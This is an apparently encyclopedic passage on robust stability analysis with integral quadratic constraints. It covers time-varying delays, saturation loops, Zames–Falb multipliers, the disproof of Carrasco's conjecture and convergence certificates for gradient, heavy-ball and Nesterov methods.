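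Pfifer and Seiler (2015), in *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems*, draw such constraints as disks in the complex plane. The values of $e^{-j\omega\theta}-1$ lie on a circle of radius 1 around $-1$. The magnitude bound is a disk centered at zero whose edge passes through the value for the longest delay, $\theta_0$. Pfifer and Seiler propose a disk with half that radius, with a diameter running from zero to the same value. When $\omega\theta_0 < \pi$, this smaller disk contains the values for all shorter delays and excludes those for time advances. They enlarge it at higher frequencies.

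They tested both on a linearized feedback loop that loses stability at a delay of 2.05 seconds. The energy constraint combined with the disk around zero certified stability only for delays up to 0.06 seconds, because that disk is large at high frequencies and contains destabilizing values that no delay can produce. Using the smaller disk instead raised the limit to 1.96 seconds. A weight that shrinks at high frequency would also fix the problem, but it would add filter states. With the loop's polynomial nonlinear terms restored, the smaller disk certified delays up to 1.09 seconds.

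### Delays that vary

A varying delay $\theta(t)$ can increase a signal's energy. *Robust Stability Analysis of Linear Systems with Time-Varying Delays* (Kao and Rantzer, 2005) gives an example in which a pulse of height 1 and length $\epsilon$ enters a delay that grows as $\theta(t) = t$ until it reaches $\theta_0$. While the delay grows, the output stays at the input's value at time zero, so the output pulse lasts $\theta_0 + \epsilon$. The energy therefore increases by the factor $(\theta_0+\epsilon)/\epsilon$, which grows without bound as $\epsilon$ shrinks, however small $\theta_0 > 0$ is.

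A limit on the rate removes the problem. If $|\dot\theta| \le r < 1$, substituting $s = t - \theta(t)$ gives

$$\int v(t-\theta(t))^2\,dt = \int \frac{v(s)^2}{1-\dot\theta}\,ds \le \frac{1}{1-r}\,\|v\|^2 .$$

In terms of the difference $u$, this is the constraint $\frac{1}{1-r}\|v\|^2 - \|v+u\|^2 \ge 0$, which holds for delays of any length. A second bound depends on the length of the delay but not on how fast it varies. If $v$ is the integral of a signal $w$, then $u(t)$ is minus the integral of $w$ over the last $\theta(t)$ time units, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\|u\| \le \theta_0\|w\|$. Kao and Rantzer prove in *Stability Criteria for Systems with Bounded Uncertain Time-Varying Delay* that neither bound can be improved.

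Kao and Rantzer (2007), in *Stability analysis of systems with uncertain time-varying delays*, merge the two bounds into one constraint, $\|u\| \le \|\phi v\|$, where the filter $\phi$ satisfies

$$|\phi(j\omega)| > \min\left(\theta_0|\omega|,\; 1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right).$$

Pfifer and Seiler add a related constraint based on their smaller disk. Their proof, modeled on Kao and Rantzer's, splits $v$ into a slow and a fast part and bounds the response to each. It then treats the sum of the two norms as the norm of $v$, but that sum can be up to $\sqrt2$ times larger. The argument therefore justifies such constraints only if $\phi$ is enlarged by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Using the two basic bounds separately, with nonnegative weights, avoids this error.

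The weights must be constant here unless a swapping lemma accounts for the variation, and this restriction can make the results conservative. In a two-state example from Kao and Rantzer, the system remains stable for constant delays up to about 6.17, but their constant multipliers certified stability only for delays up to 4.5. Kao's *On Robustness of Discrete-Time LTI Systems with Varying Time Delays* derives corresponding constraints for discrete time.

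### The saturation loop with an uncertain delay

The measurement in the saturation loop now has a delay of at most $\theta_0$. The small-gain theorem certifies gains $k < 1.37$ for every delay. Without a delay, a Zames–Falb constraint certified every positive $k$.

Megretski and Rantzer stack the two kinds of knowledge. They describe the saturation by the Zames–Falb constraint with $H(s) = -1/(s+1)$ and the delay by its magnitude bound and energy constraint, both with free frequency weights. Near zero the actuator does not saturate, so the loop is linear there, and the gain at which this linear loop becomes unstable is an upper limit for any certificate. Evaluating condition 3 over all frequencies gives these approximate limits on $k$, with the plain sector constraint for comparison:

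| Longest delay $\theta_0$ | Small gain | Delay and sector | Delay and Zames–Falb | Linear loop becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 8.12 | no limit | never |
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 1.75 | 2.4 |

The certified region lies under a curve that falls steeply as the delay grows and follows the true boundary fairly closely. The better of the two saturation constraints reaches about three quarters of the linear limit at $\theta_0 = 0.1$ and more than 90% at 0.5 and 1. The Zames–Falb multiplier helps at short delays because it corrects the phase at low frequency. At longer delays the critical frequency is lower, and the multiplier's extra phase shift there adds to that of the delay. A solver with both constraints can do at least as well as either column. These constraints do not determine whether the system is stable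 for gains between the certified limit and the linear one.

At about $\theta_0 = 3.24$ the linear limit itself falls to 1.37. From there on the small-gain theorem is exact.

### Where the bounds come from

Every number in the table is based on the assumption that the delay is constant and never exceeds $\theta_0$. If a component violates its assumed bound, the certificate no longer applies, though the loop may still be stable. The method does not supply the bounds. Kao and Rantzer take the limits on the delay's size and variation as given. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Robust control synthesis for uncertain linear systems with input saturation*, likewise assume a known bound on every time-varying parameter when they design controllers with saturation and parameter constraints in one program.

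The bound on a delay's rate of change can fail in ordinary operation. When a network drops a packet and the receiver keeps using the last measurement, the age of that measurement grows by one second per second. The rate is then $r = 1$, so the constraint that requires $r < 1$ does not apply, even if the delay stays short. The constraint based on the integral of $w$ still holds, provided $\theta_0$ is at least as long as the longest gap.

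The engineer must get these figures from physics, data sheets or measurements, and a measured maximum is only the largest value seen so far. A more cautious bound makes the certificate cover more cases but shrinks the certified range, as the table shows for the delay. Jönsson describes theoretical analysis as a complement to experiments and simulations that can help verify critical cases.

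## Stable loops that the tests fail to certify

As Megretski and Rantzer noted in 1995, a failed search proves only that some bounded component satisfying all the chosen constraints destabilizes the loop. But an engineer with a saturating actuator needs to know whether a memoryless function with the same slope restriction can destabilize the loop.

### Destabilizing components outside the intended class

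For the saturation loop, the circle criterion stops at $k = 8.12$, although the loop is stable for every positive $k$. The filter

$$\Delta(s) = \frac{s}{s+0.81}$$

shows why the criterion cannot go further. Its frequency response satisfies $\mathrm{Re}\,\Delta = |\Delta|^2$, so it meets the constraint for the sector $[0,1]$ at every frequency. With this filter in place of the saturation, the loop has the characteristic polynomial

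$$s^4 + (k+2.81)s^3 + 3.62s^2 + 2.62s + 0.81 ,$$

which acquires unstable roots just above $k = 8.12$. At the frequency where the oscillation starts, the filter advances a sine wave by 59 degrees, and no saturation can do that.

*Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Khong and Kao, 2019) shows how to build such a filter for a general multiplier. Khong and Kao factor $\Pi$ so that the constraint becomes a gain bound of 1 on transformed signals. If $G$ violates condition 3, its transformed version has gain at least 1 at some frequency. A filter with gain at most 1 can then sustain an oscillation at that frequency, and undoing the transformation gives the destabilizing $\Delta$. The proof requires a rational $\Pi$ with a suitable J-spectral factorization, $\Pi_{11} \ge 0$ and $\Pi_{22} < 0$. Under these assumptions, condition 3 is exact for the class of all stable linear time-invariant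 components that satisfy the constraint.

Kharitenko also cites a 1993 paper by Megretski for the claim that the circle criterion is necessary when the sector-bounded component is static (memoryless) but may vary with time. This cannot be right as stated for a single memoryless component. A counterexample is the spring $\ddot x + 0.1\,\dot x + (1+a\delta(t))x = 0$ with $|\delta(t)| \le 1$, which the circle criterion certifies only for $a$ below about 0.1. The most harmful timing makes the spring stiff while the mass moves inward and soft while it moves outward. Without damping, each half-swing then multiplies the amplitude by $\sqrt{(1+a)/(1-a)}$. Damping removes about 15% of the amplitude per half-swing, so the motion dies out for every $a$ below about 0.157. The criterion is exact only if the component may also have memory.

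Khong and Su (2020), in *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators*, found the same dependence on the class in continuous time. If a loop is uniformly stable with every member of a certain class of nonlinear components with memory, a suitable Zames–Falb multiplier must exist. Their proof does not settle whether stability with the memoryless members alone is enough to guarantee a multiplier. Stability with the linear time-invariant members, which are constant gains, is not enough, because counterexamples to Kalman's conjecture are stable with all the permitted gains but no multiplier can certify them.

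### How far a multiplier can turn the phase

Consider a discrete-time loop $v = Gu$, $u = \varphi(v)$, where $\varphi$ has slopes between 0 and $\beta$ and $\varphi(0) = 0$. The Zames–Falb test for general monotone functions asks for numbers $h_i \ge 0$ with sum at most 1 such that

$$\mathrm{Re}\left[M(z)F(z)\right] > 0 \;\text{ for all } |z| = 1, \qquad M(z) = 1 - \sum_{i\ne0} h_i z^{-i}, \qquad F(z) = \frac1\beta - G(z) .$$

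At frequencies where $F$ has a negative real part, $M$ must shift the phase of $F$ enough to make the real part of $MF$ positive. If the 90-degree limit on the phase of Zames–Falb multipliers were their only limit, Kalman's conjecture would be true. The conjecture is false, so the phase of these multipliers must be limited in other ways too.

Zhang, Carrasco and Heath (2020), in *Duality bounds for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers*, derived a stricter limit for single frequencies. Suppose a sampled sine wave repeats after $T$ steps. The factor $z^{-i}$ then takes only $T$ different values, and $M$ is a mixture of the numbers $1 - z^{-i}$ and a nonnegative constant. None of these numbers has a phase beyond

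$$90^\circ - \frac{180^\circ}{T},$$

so neither does $M$. For a three-step wave the limit is 30 degrees. Zhang and colleagues also constructed multipliers that reach the limit, so it cannot be improved. If the frequency is an irrational multiple of $\pi$, the samples never repeat and the limit returns to 90 degrees.

Therefore, no multiplier exists if $F$ lies within $180^\circ/T$ of the negative real axis at such a frequency. Seiler and Carrasco's 2020 method constructs a destabilizing function under the same phase condition, so a failure detected at a single such frequency proves that the loop is unstable for some function in the intended class.

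The four-step loop from the discussion of Kalman's conjecture shows how sharp this can be. An earlier limit by Wang and colleagues, which uses a whole frequency interval, rules out multipliers only above slope 1.4603. The single-frequency rule with $T = 7$ rules them out from 1.3029 on. At that slope the loop has a seven-step cycle:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
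| $y$ | 1.260 | 0.480 | −0.782 | −1.575 | −1.303 | −0.170 | 0.971 |
| $\varphi(y)$ | 1.002 | 0.625 | −0.221 | −0.899 | −0.899 | −0.221 | 0.625 |

Joining these points with straight lines, in order of $y$, gives a function through the origin whose slopes are 0 and about 1.303. Multipliers certify slopes up to 1.3028, so the test is almost exact for this loop.

Continuous time has no single-frequency limit, because a multiplier with a very short delay can have a phase close to 90 degrees over any chosen band. Megretski showed in the 1990s that a multiplier cannot have a large phase of one sign in a low band and a large phase of the opposite sign in a high band. Wang and colleagues extended this result to more general pairs of bands. They also found that Megretski's figure does not apply to the larger set of multipliers for odd functions, although he had stated that it did. In one of their examples,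 the limit is about 31 degrees for general multipliers and 56 degrees for multipliers for odd functions.

They applied it to the plant $s^2/(s^2+0.5s+1)^2$, which did not appear to settle when simulated with a one-sided saturation. For large slopes, a multiplier would have to shift the phase by 87.98 degrees in one direction at frequencies between 0.0225 and 0.0351, and by the same amount in the other direction between about 28.5 and 44.5. The limit for this pair of bands is 87.79 degrees, so no multiplier for general monotone functions works at every slope.

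### Ruling out every multiplier

One frequency is not always enough. The plant in the rest of this section is

$$G(z) = \frac{1.1z+0.6}{z^2+1.8z+0.9},$$

which is stable with every constant gain from 0 up to about 2.176. Set the slope limit to $\beta = 2$. To show that no multiplier exists, choose a few frequencies and give each a nonnegative weight. A suitable $M$ would make $\mathrm{Re}[MF]$ positive at each of them, so the weighted sum would be positive too.

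Give weight 5 to the frequency $2\pi/5$ and weight 1 to $4\pi/5$. At both frequencies a delay of five steps changes nothing, so only four delays need checking, plus the constant 1:

| Term in $M$ | $1$ | $1-z^{-1}$ | $1-z^{-2}$ | $1-z^{-3}$ | $1-z^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of $\mathrm{Re}[\,\cdot\,F]$ | −1.58 | −4.98 | −0.33 | −2.17 | −0.42 |

Every multiplier is a combination of such terms with nonnegative coefficients, so its weighted sum is never positive. Therefore, no Zames–Falb multiplier for general monotone functions, however long, can certify slope 2. Suitable weights exist at these two frequencies for every slope from about 1.8408 to 2.

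Engineers call this a duality bound, because the weights solve the dual of the search for a multiplier. Jönsson developed the idea in continuous time, where it is often hard to choose suitable frequencies. In discrete time, Zhang and colleagues use an evenly spaced grid and find the weights with a linear program, an optimization problem with only linear conditions. In all their examples, the gap between the gains that a multiplier certifies and the gains at which no multiplier exists was small.

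They also used the bounds to prove that the set of plants with a suitable multiplier is not convex, so a weighted average of two certifiable plants may have no suitable multiplier. They see this as a likely reason engineers have rarely used the method to design controllers.

### Carrasco's conjecture

Wang and colleagues conjectured that whenever no suitable multiplier exists, some function in the class destabilizes the loop. This is now called Carrasco's conjecture. Evidence like the near-match for the four-step loop made it plausible, and Zhang and colleagues also took the small gaps in their examples as support.

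Su, Seiler and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers*, set out what a proof would need. They showed that time-varying multipliers, which can compare any two moments in isolation, describe monotone functions exactly, and that if a time-varying multiplier certifies a time-invariant plant, a time-invariant multiplier does too. The obstacle was the S-procedure, the step between these results. This step required proving that a destabilizing function exists whenever no weights can be found, but the available theorem handled only finitely many constraints.

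Kharitenko and Scherer (2022), in *On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems*, found a class of loops for which the test is exact. Each loop connects $d$ identical copies of $G$ through one function $\Phi$ from $d$ inputs to $d$ outputs. Just as a monotone function of one variable is the derivative of a convex function, $\Phi$ is the gradient of a convex function of $d$ variables, or a multivalued version of that gradient, with a corresponding slope restriction.

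A multiplier that certifies one copy certifies any number of copies, because the frequency condition repeats. The test therefore cannot succeed if the larger loop is unstable for some $d$. Kharitenko and Scherer proved the converse, that if the test fails, some $d$ and some $\Phi$ make the gain of the larger loop arbitrarily large. When a multiplier exists, let $\epsilon$ be the largest margin in the frequency condition that a multiplier with central coefficient at most 1 can achieve. The worst-case gain over all $d$ and $\Phi$ is then at least $1/\sqrt{8\epsilon}$.

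The construction starts from weights like the 5 and 1 above, which set how much energy a periodic signal carries at each frequency but not its phases. Averaging over all time shifts turns the weights into a matrix, and factoring the matrix yields a list of vectors, one for each time step. The vectors generally need several channels. Five copies of the example plant were enough to produce an undamped five-step oscillation.

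Sometimes a similar construction does yield a function of one variable. Gyotoku and colleagues studied constant multipliers for a function that acts on several channels. If the solution of the dual program has rank one and meets a sign condition, its entries give a nonzero equilibrium of the loop and the input and output of each channel there. Straight lines through these input-output pairs define a destabilizing function with slopes between 0 and 1. A solution of higher rank does not show whether such a function exists.

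Kharitenko and Scherer suspected that Carrasco's conjecture was false. Using copies in a similar way makes a standard bound for linear uncertainty exact, although the bound can be loose for the original problem.

### A stable loop without a multiplier

In July 2026 Kharitenko disproved the conjecture in discrete time. The work began with the question of whether Zames–Falb constraints capture every quadratic inequality that monotone functions satisfy. Those constraints contain only products of inputs with outputs, whereas a general quadratic inequality can also contain products of inputs at different times, or of outputs at different times.

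ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, an AI model made by OpenAI, found an example with only two time steps. Let $x = (x_0,x_1)$ be the inputs of a nondecreasing function with $\varphi(0) = 0$, and $y = (y_0,y_1)$ its outputs. Then

$$|x|^2 + |y|^2 + 2y^\top Bx \ge 0, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac34 & 1 \\ -2 & \tfrac34 \end{bmatrix}.$$

To prove this, it is enough to show that $y^\top Bx \ge -|x|\,|y|$, since the left side is then at least $(|x|-|y|)^2$. Suppose first that both inputs are nonnegative and $x_0$ is the larger. The outputs have the same order, so we can write $x = (a+b,\,a)$ and $y = (c+d,\,c)$ with nonnegative $a,b,c,d$. Then

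$$y^\top Bx = \tfrac12ac - \tfrac54bc + \tfrac74ad + \tfrac34bd \;\ge\; -\tfrac54bc .$$

But $|x| \ge b$ and $|y| \ge \sqrt2\,c$, so $|x|\,|y|$ is at least $1.41\,bc$. The cases in which $x_1$ is larger or the inputs have opposite signs work the same way, and the remaining cases follow by reversing all signs.

Zames–Falb constraints do not imply this inequality. If they did, subtracting one of them would leave an expression that is nonnegative for all $x$ and $y$, whether or not a monotone function connects them. A two-step Zames–Falb constraint has a matrix

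$$M = \begin{bmatrix} p & -q \\ -r & s \end{bmatrix}, \qquad q, r \ge 0, \quad q, r \le s ,$$

and the remainder is nonnegative everywhere only if $B - M$ has norm at most 1. Its second column is $(1+q,\ \tfrac34-s)$, which forces $q = 0$ and $s = \tfrac34$. Then $r \le \tfrac34$, so the lower left entry, $-2+r$, is at most $-1.25$. Its size exceeds 1, which is a contradiction.

### The copositive test

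The numbers $a,b,c,d$ in this proof are gaps between neighboring values, counting zero as one of the values. The inequality has to hold only for nonnegative gaps. A symmetric matrix $Q$ is copositive if $w^\top Qw \ge 0$ for every vector $w$ without negative entries. This is weaker than positive semidefiniteness. For example, the form $2w_1w_2$ is copositive but negative when $w_1$ and $w_2$ have opposite signs.

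Kharitenko used this idea to describe all valid quadratic inequalities over $N$ time steps. For each possible order of the $N$ inputs and zero, writing the inequality in terms of the gaps between them gives a matrix. The inequality is valid exactly when all these matrices are copositive. A valid inequality becomes a hard constraint when it is applied at every time step to the latest $N$ inputs and outputs. A dissipation inequality with a nonnegative storage function then proves stability.

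The exact version of this test is intractable for two reasons. There are $(N+1)!$ orders, which is 120 for four steps and 5040 for six. Deciding whether a single matrix is copositive is also co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large matrices. Kharitenko therefore asked for something stricter that a semidefinite program can check: each matrix must be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries. These are the largest slopes that each test certified for the example plant:

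| Number of steps $N$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zames–Falb constraints | 0.2845 | 0.8035 | 1.7046 | 1.7336 | 1.8315 |
| Copositive test, stricter form | 0.3317 | 1.2304 | 2.0784 | 2.1466 | 2.1466 |

Longer Zames–Falb multipliers certify slopes up to about 1.8408, the limit set by the duality bound. Kharitenko and Scherer had put this limit at 1.86. The copositive test certifies slopes almost up to $73/34 \approx 2.1471$, where the loop becomes unstable. At that slope, let $\varphi$ be zero for $v \ge -0.2673$ and a straight line of slope $73/34$ below that. The loop then has a three-step cycle in which $v$ takes the values 0.541, $-0.733$ and $-0.267$, and $\varphi$ outputs 0, $-1$ and 0.

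The figures in the table come from a solver that rounds its numbers, so Kharitenko published an exact certificate for slope 2 with four time steps. It consists of two symmetric $8 \times 8$ matrices, one for the constraint and one for the storage function. Their entries are all multiples of $10^{-5}$, and the matrices satisfy the conditions exactly. The duality bound with weights 5 and 1 proves that no multiplier exists at the same slope, so the conjecture is false.

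This is compatible with the exactness result for copies of $G$. At slope 2, the five-copy loop oscillates with some gradient function, while the single loop is stable with every slope-restricted function. The copositive test relies on sorting the inputs along a line, which is not possible for vectors with five components.

Kharitenko suggests that terminal costs might strengthen the test further. But the known terminal costs for Zames–Falb multipliers depend on the special rows and columns of their matrices and do not carry over easily. As of November 2026, no one seems to have disproved the conjecture in continuous time.

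## Convergence proofs for optimization algorithms

A gradient-based optimization algorithm with fixed step sizes is a discrete-time Lur'e system in which the algorithm's arithmetic is the known linear part and the gradient of the function being minimized is the uncertain block. A stability proof for this loop shows that the algorithm finds the minimum of every function in a class.

Let $f$ be the function and $x_\star$ its minimizer. For two numbers $0 < m < L$, assume that the gradients $u = \nabla f(v)$ and $u' = \nabla f(v')$ at any two points satisfy

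$$(L+m)(u-u')^\top(v-v') \ge mL\,|v-v'|^2 + |u-u'|^2 .$$

For a function of one variable, this is the slope restriction $[m,L]$ on the gradient. Optimization researchers call such an $f$ $L$-smooth and $m$-strongly convex. The condition number $\kappa = L/m$ is large when $f$ can curve much more sharply in some places or directions than in others.

Several standard algorithms have the form

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \beta(x_k - x_{k-1}) - \alpha u_k, \qquad v_k = x_k + \gamma(x_k - x_{k-1}), \qquad u_k = \nabla f(v_k).$$

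Gradient descent has $\beta = \gamma = 0$, so each step follows the negative gradient. B. T. Polyak's heavy-ball method has $\gamma = 0$ and adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step as momentum. Y. Nesterov's accelerated method sets $\gamma = \beta$, so it evaluates the gradient at a point ahead of the current one.

The first two equations are the nominal system $G$, with state $(x_k, x_{k-1})$. Its matrix $A$ always has an eigenvalue at 1, because the algorithm must be able to stay at any point where the gradient is zero. $G$ therefore contains an integrator and has infinite gain, which the theorem for hard constraints allows.

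### From stability to a rate

Users want to know how fast an algorithm converges. It has rate $\rho$ if $|x_k - x_\star| \le c\,\rho^k$ for some constant $c$ that depends on the starting point. Lessard, Recht and Packard adapted the IQC method to prove such rates in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*. Let $V_k$ be a positive quadratic function of the state at step $k$, measured from its value at the minimizer, and let $s_k$ be the quadratic expression in the constraint. The matrix inequality now has to ensure

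$$V_{k+1} - \rho^2 V_k + \lambda s_k \le 0 \quad \text{with } \lambda \ge 0 .$$

Multiplying the inequality at step $t$ by $\rho^{-2t}$ and adding the results makes the terms in $V$ cancel in pairs. What remains is $V_k \le \rho^{2k}V_0$, provided that

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k} \rho^{-2t}s_t \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } k .$$

This is a hard constraint with exponentially growing weights. A sector bound satisfies it for any $\rho$, because each $s_t$ is nonnegative. The off-by-one constraint needs a change, since some of its terms can be negative. Write $\tilde u_t = u_t - m(v_t - x_\star)$, which has slopes between 0 and $L-m$, and multiply the older values by $\rho^2$:

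$$s_t = \tilde u_t^\top\left[(L-m)\left((v_t - x_\star) - \rho^2 (v_{t-1} - x_\star)\right) - (\tilde u_t - \rho^2\tilde u_{t-1})\right].$$

The earlier proof used nonnegative numbers $q_t$ built from function values. The same argument now gives $s_t \ge q_t - \rho^2q_{t-1}$, so the weighted sum is at least $\rho^{-2k}q_k \ge 0$.

The matrix inequality can be solved without knowing $x_\star$, which cancels out. For a fixed $\rho$ the inequality is an LMI, and bisection finds the smallest $\rho$ for which it has a solution.

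### Gradient descent by hand

For gradient descent, $V = |x - x_\star|^2$ and the sector bound are enough. The matrix inequality is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1-\rho^2-2\lambda mL & \lambda(L+m)-\alpha \\ \lambda(L+m)-\alpha & \alpha^2-2\lambda \end{bmatrix} \le 0 .$$

Take the step size $\alpha = 2/(L+m)$ and set $\lambda = \alpha^2/2$. The off-diagonal entries and the lower right entry then vanish, which leaves the condition

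$$\rho^2 \ge 1 - \alpha^2mL = 1 - \frac{4mL}{(L+m)^2} = \left(\frac{L-m}{L+m}\right)^2 .$$

The rate is therefore $\rho = (\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$. It cannot be improved for this step size, because on $f(x) = \tfrac12 m x^2$ each step multiplies the error by exactly this factor. At $\kappa = 100$, gradient descent takes about 115 steps to reduce the error tenfold.

For other step sizes, the same calculation gives $\rho = \max(|1-\alpha m|, |1-\alpha L|)$. Since the proof uses only the sector bound, $f$ may change at every step as long as the minimizer stays the same.

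### The computed rates

For methods with momentum, Lessard and colleagues solved the inequality numerically. A typical program has a $3\times3$ matrix $P$, three scalar unknowns and a $5\times5$ matrix inequality, and a laptop solves it in under 10 milliseconds. The program's size does not depend on the number of variables of $f$ because it treats every coordinate alike, which they proved does not weaken the resulting bound.

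| Method | Tuning | Rate on quadratic functions | Certified for the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\alpha = \frac{2}{L+m}$ | $\frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}$ | the same rate |
| Nesterov | $\alpha = \frac1L,\ \beta = \frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}$ | $1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}$ | better than Nesterov's bound $\sqrt{1-1/\sqrt\kappa}$ |
| Heavy-ball | $\sqrt\beta = 1-\frac{2}{\sqrt\kappa+1},\ \alpha = \frac{(1+\sqrt\beta)^2}{L}$ | $\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}$ | convergence only for $\kappa$ up to about 18 |

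The certificate for Nesterov's method fails above $\kappa \approx 11.7$ if it uses only the sector bound. Such a certificate must also cover functions that change at every step, and momentum built up on one function can be harmful on the next. The weighted off-by-one constraint removes this limit because it compares gradients of the same function. Lessard and colleagues found that the certified number of steps was within a factor of 1.4 of the number needed for quadratics. The factor of 1.4 can hold only over a limited range of $\kappa$. *The exact worst-case asymptotic rate of Nesterov acceleration for strongly convex optimization* (2026) proves that the true rate approaches $1 - 2/(3\sqrt\kappa)$ for large $\kappa$, which means 1.5 times as many steps as on quadratics.

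### The heavy-ball cycle

Polyak's tuning is the best possible for quadratics, so the limit at $\kappa \approx 18$ could have been a weakness of the certificate. Lessard and colleagues used it as a hint and looked for a counterexample at larger $\kappa$. They found one with $m = 1$ and $L = 25$, a function of one variable whose gradient is

$$\nabla f(x) = 25x - 24\,\min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ x-1)\bigr) .$$

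This gradient has slope 1 between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ and slope 25 everywhere else.

With $\alpha = 1/9$ and $\beta = 4/9$, the heavy-ball method is

$$x_{k+1} = \tfrac{13}{9}x_k - \tfrac49x_{k-1} - \tfrac19\nabla f(x_k) .$$

It can repeat the values

$$\frac{792}{1225} \approx 0.65, \qquad -\frac{2208}{1225} \approx -1.80, \qquad \frac{2592}{1225} \approx 2.12$$

forever, although the minimum is at zero. Substituting them into the formula confirms the cycle with exact fractions. All three points lie where the gradient has slope 25, so a small deviation $d$ obeys $d_{k+1} = -\tfrac43d_k - \tfrac49d_{k-1}$ and shrinks. The cycle therefore attracts nearby trajectories. In simulations, runs that started from rest between 3.07 and 3.46 ended up in it.

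This is the same kind of failure as in the counterexamples to Kalman's conjecture. If we replace the gradient with $\lambda x$ for any constant $\lambda$ from 1 to 25, the eigenvalues solve

$$z^2 - \tfrac{13-\lambda}{9}z + \tfrac49 = 0$$

and have magnitude exactly $2/3$. Every linear test thus predicts fast convergence. On the cycle, the effective gain $\nabla f(x)/x$ is 25 at two of the points and about 13.7 at the third. The oscillation is also hidden, because a run that starts close enough to the minimum converges.

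Hernanz (2026) recounts in *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions* how later work made the limit precise. Badithela and Seiler solved the matrix inequality analytically, and the certified rate reaches 1 at $\kappa = 9+4\sqrt5 \approx 17.94$. Pasechniuk-Vilensky then proved in *Two Answers on Heavy-Ball Dynamics* (2026) that Polyak's tuning converges on the whole class when $\kappa$ is below this value and fails to converge on some function when $\kappa$ is at or above it. The weighted off-by-one constraint is therefore exact for determining whether this algorithm converges.

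Other tunings converge at larger $\kappa$, but they are little faster than gradient descent. An accelerated method has a rate of the form $1 - c/\sqrt\kappa$, compared with $1 - c/\kappa$ for gradient descent. Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut proved that no fixed tuning of heavy-ball accelerates on functions of two or more variables. *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D* (Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to functions of one variable.

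Hernanz showed that, for functions of two or more variables, the best rate heavy-ball can achieve over all tunings is $1 - c/\kappa$, where $c$ tends to 8 as $\kappa$ grows. Gradient descent has $c$ close to 2. If a tuning is faster than $1 - 8/\kappa$ on quadratics, there is a function of two variables on which the iterates spiral inward by only that factor per step. To prove that heavy-ball can approach this limit, Hernanz gives an explicit tuning and a certificate based on the weighted off-by-one constraint, with positivity checked in exact arithmetic for all $\kappa \ge 400$. At $\kappa = 10{,}000$, gradient descent takes about 5000 steps to shrink the error by a factor of $e$, and this tuning takes about 1360.

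### Errors in the gradient

Suppose the algorithm receives a gradient $u$ that differs from the true gradient $w$ by at most $\delta|w|$. The map from $w$ to $u$ is then a second uncertain component, in the sector $[1-\delta, 1+\delta]$. Its constraint goes into the same program with its own weight.

Lessard and colleagues found that a 1% error in the gradient can destabilize gradient descent with $\alpha = 2/(L+m)$ once $\kappa$ exceeds 100. For a function of one variable, a relative error of $\delta$ can raise the gradient's slope from $L$ to $(1+\delta)L$. Gradient descent diverges if $\alpha$ times the slope exceeds 2, which for this step size happens when $\kappa > 1/\delta$. The shorter step $\alpha = 1/L$ tolerates any $\delta$ below 1, but its rate without errors is only $1 - 1/\kappa$, so it takes about twice as many steps. With gradient errors, Nesterov's method slows down slightly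 at moderate $\kappa$, and above a threshold value of $\kappa$ the analysis no longer certifies that it converges.

They then tried a large grid of values for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and kept the combination with the best certified rate for each $\kappa$ and $\delta$. At 1% error, the number of steps the resulting algorithms needed grew roughly like $\kappa^{0.5}$, as for Nesterov's method without errors. At 50% error, it grew like $\kappa^{0.75}$, still more slowly than for gradient descent.

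### Exact worst cases from interpolation

The constraints used so far are true of every gradient in the class, but other maps may satisfy them too. Performance estimation, which Y. Drori and M. Teboulle introduced, avoids this gap. It treats the points, gradients and function values of a run as unknowns and asks a semidefinite program for the worst run of a given length. The unknowns must come from an actual function $f$ in the class. They do exactly when every pair $i,j$ satisfies the interpolation condition

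$$f_i - f_j - u_j^\top(v_i-v_j) \ge \frac{|u_i-u_j|^2 + mL|v_i-v_j|^2 - 2m(u_i-u_j)^\top(v_i-v_j)}{2(L-m)} .$$

Adding the same condition with $i$ and $j$ exchanged cancels the function values and recovers the inequality that defines the class. The computed worst case is exact if $f$ may have enough variables, but the program grows with the number of steps. According to Lessard and colleagues, the computation becomes laborious beyond a few hundred steps.

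In *Lyapunov Functions for First-Order Methods*, Taylor, Van Scoy and Lessard (2018) combined the two approaches. They searched for a Lyapunov function that is quadratic in recent points and gradients and linear in recent function values by solving a program of fixed size. The program has a solution exactly when a function of this form proves the rate for any number of variables.

The IQC certificate is a special case. Since $\lambda s_k \ge \lambda(q_k - \rho^2q_{k-1})$, the inequality for $V$ implies

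$$V_{k+1} + \lambda q_k \le \rho^2\left(V_k + \lambda q_{k-1}\right),$$

and $q_k$ contains the function value. The program of Taylor and colleagues can therefore never give a worse rate. In their computations it gave the same rates as the IQC method for gradient descent, heavy-ball and Nesterov's method. For other algorithms, nothing guarantees that the two agree. *The AutoLyap software suite for computer-assisted Lyapunov analyses of first-order methods* (2025) makes the combined approach available for a broader range of problems. For functions that are convex but not strongly convex, *Analysis of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2017) uses Lyapunov functions that change over time to certify slower than exponential convergence.

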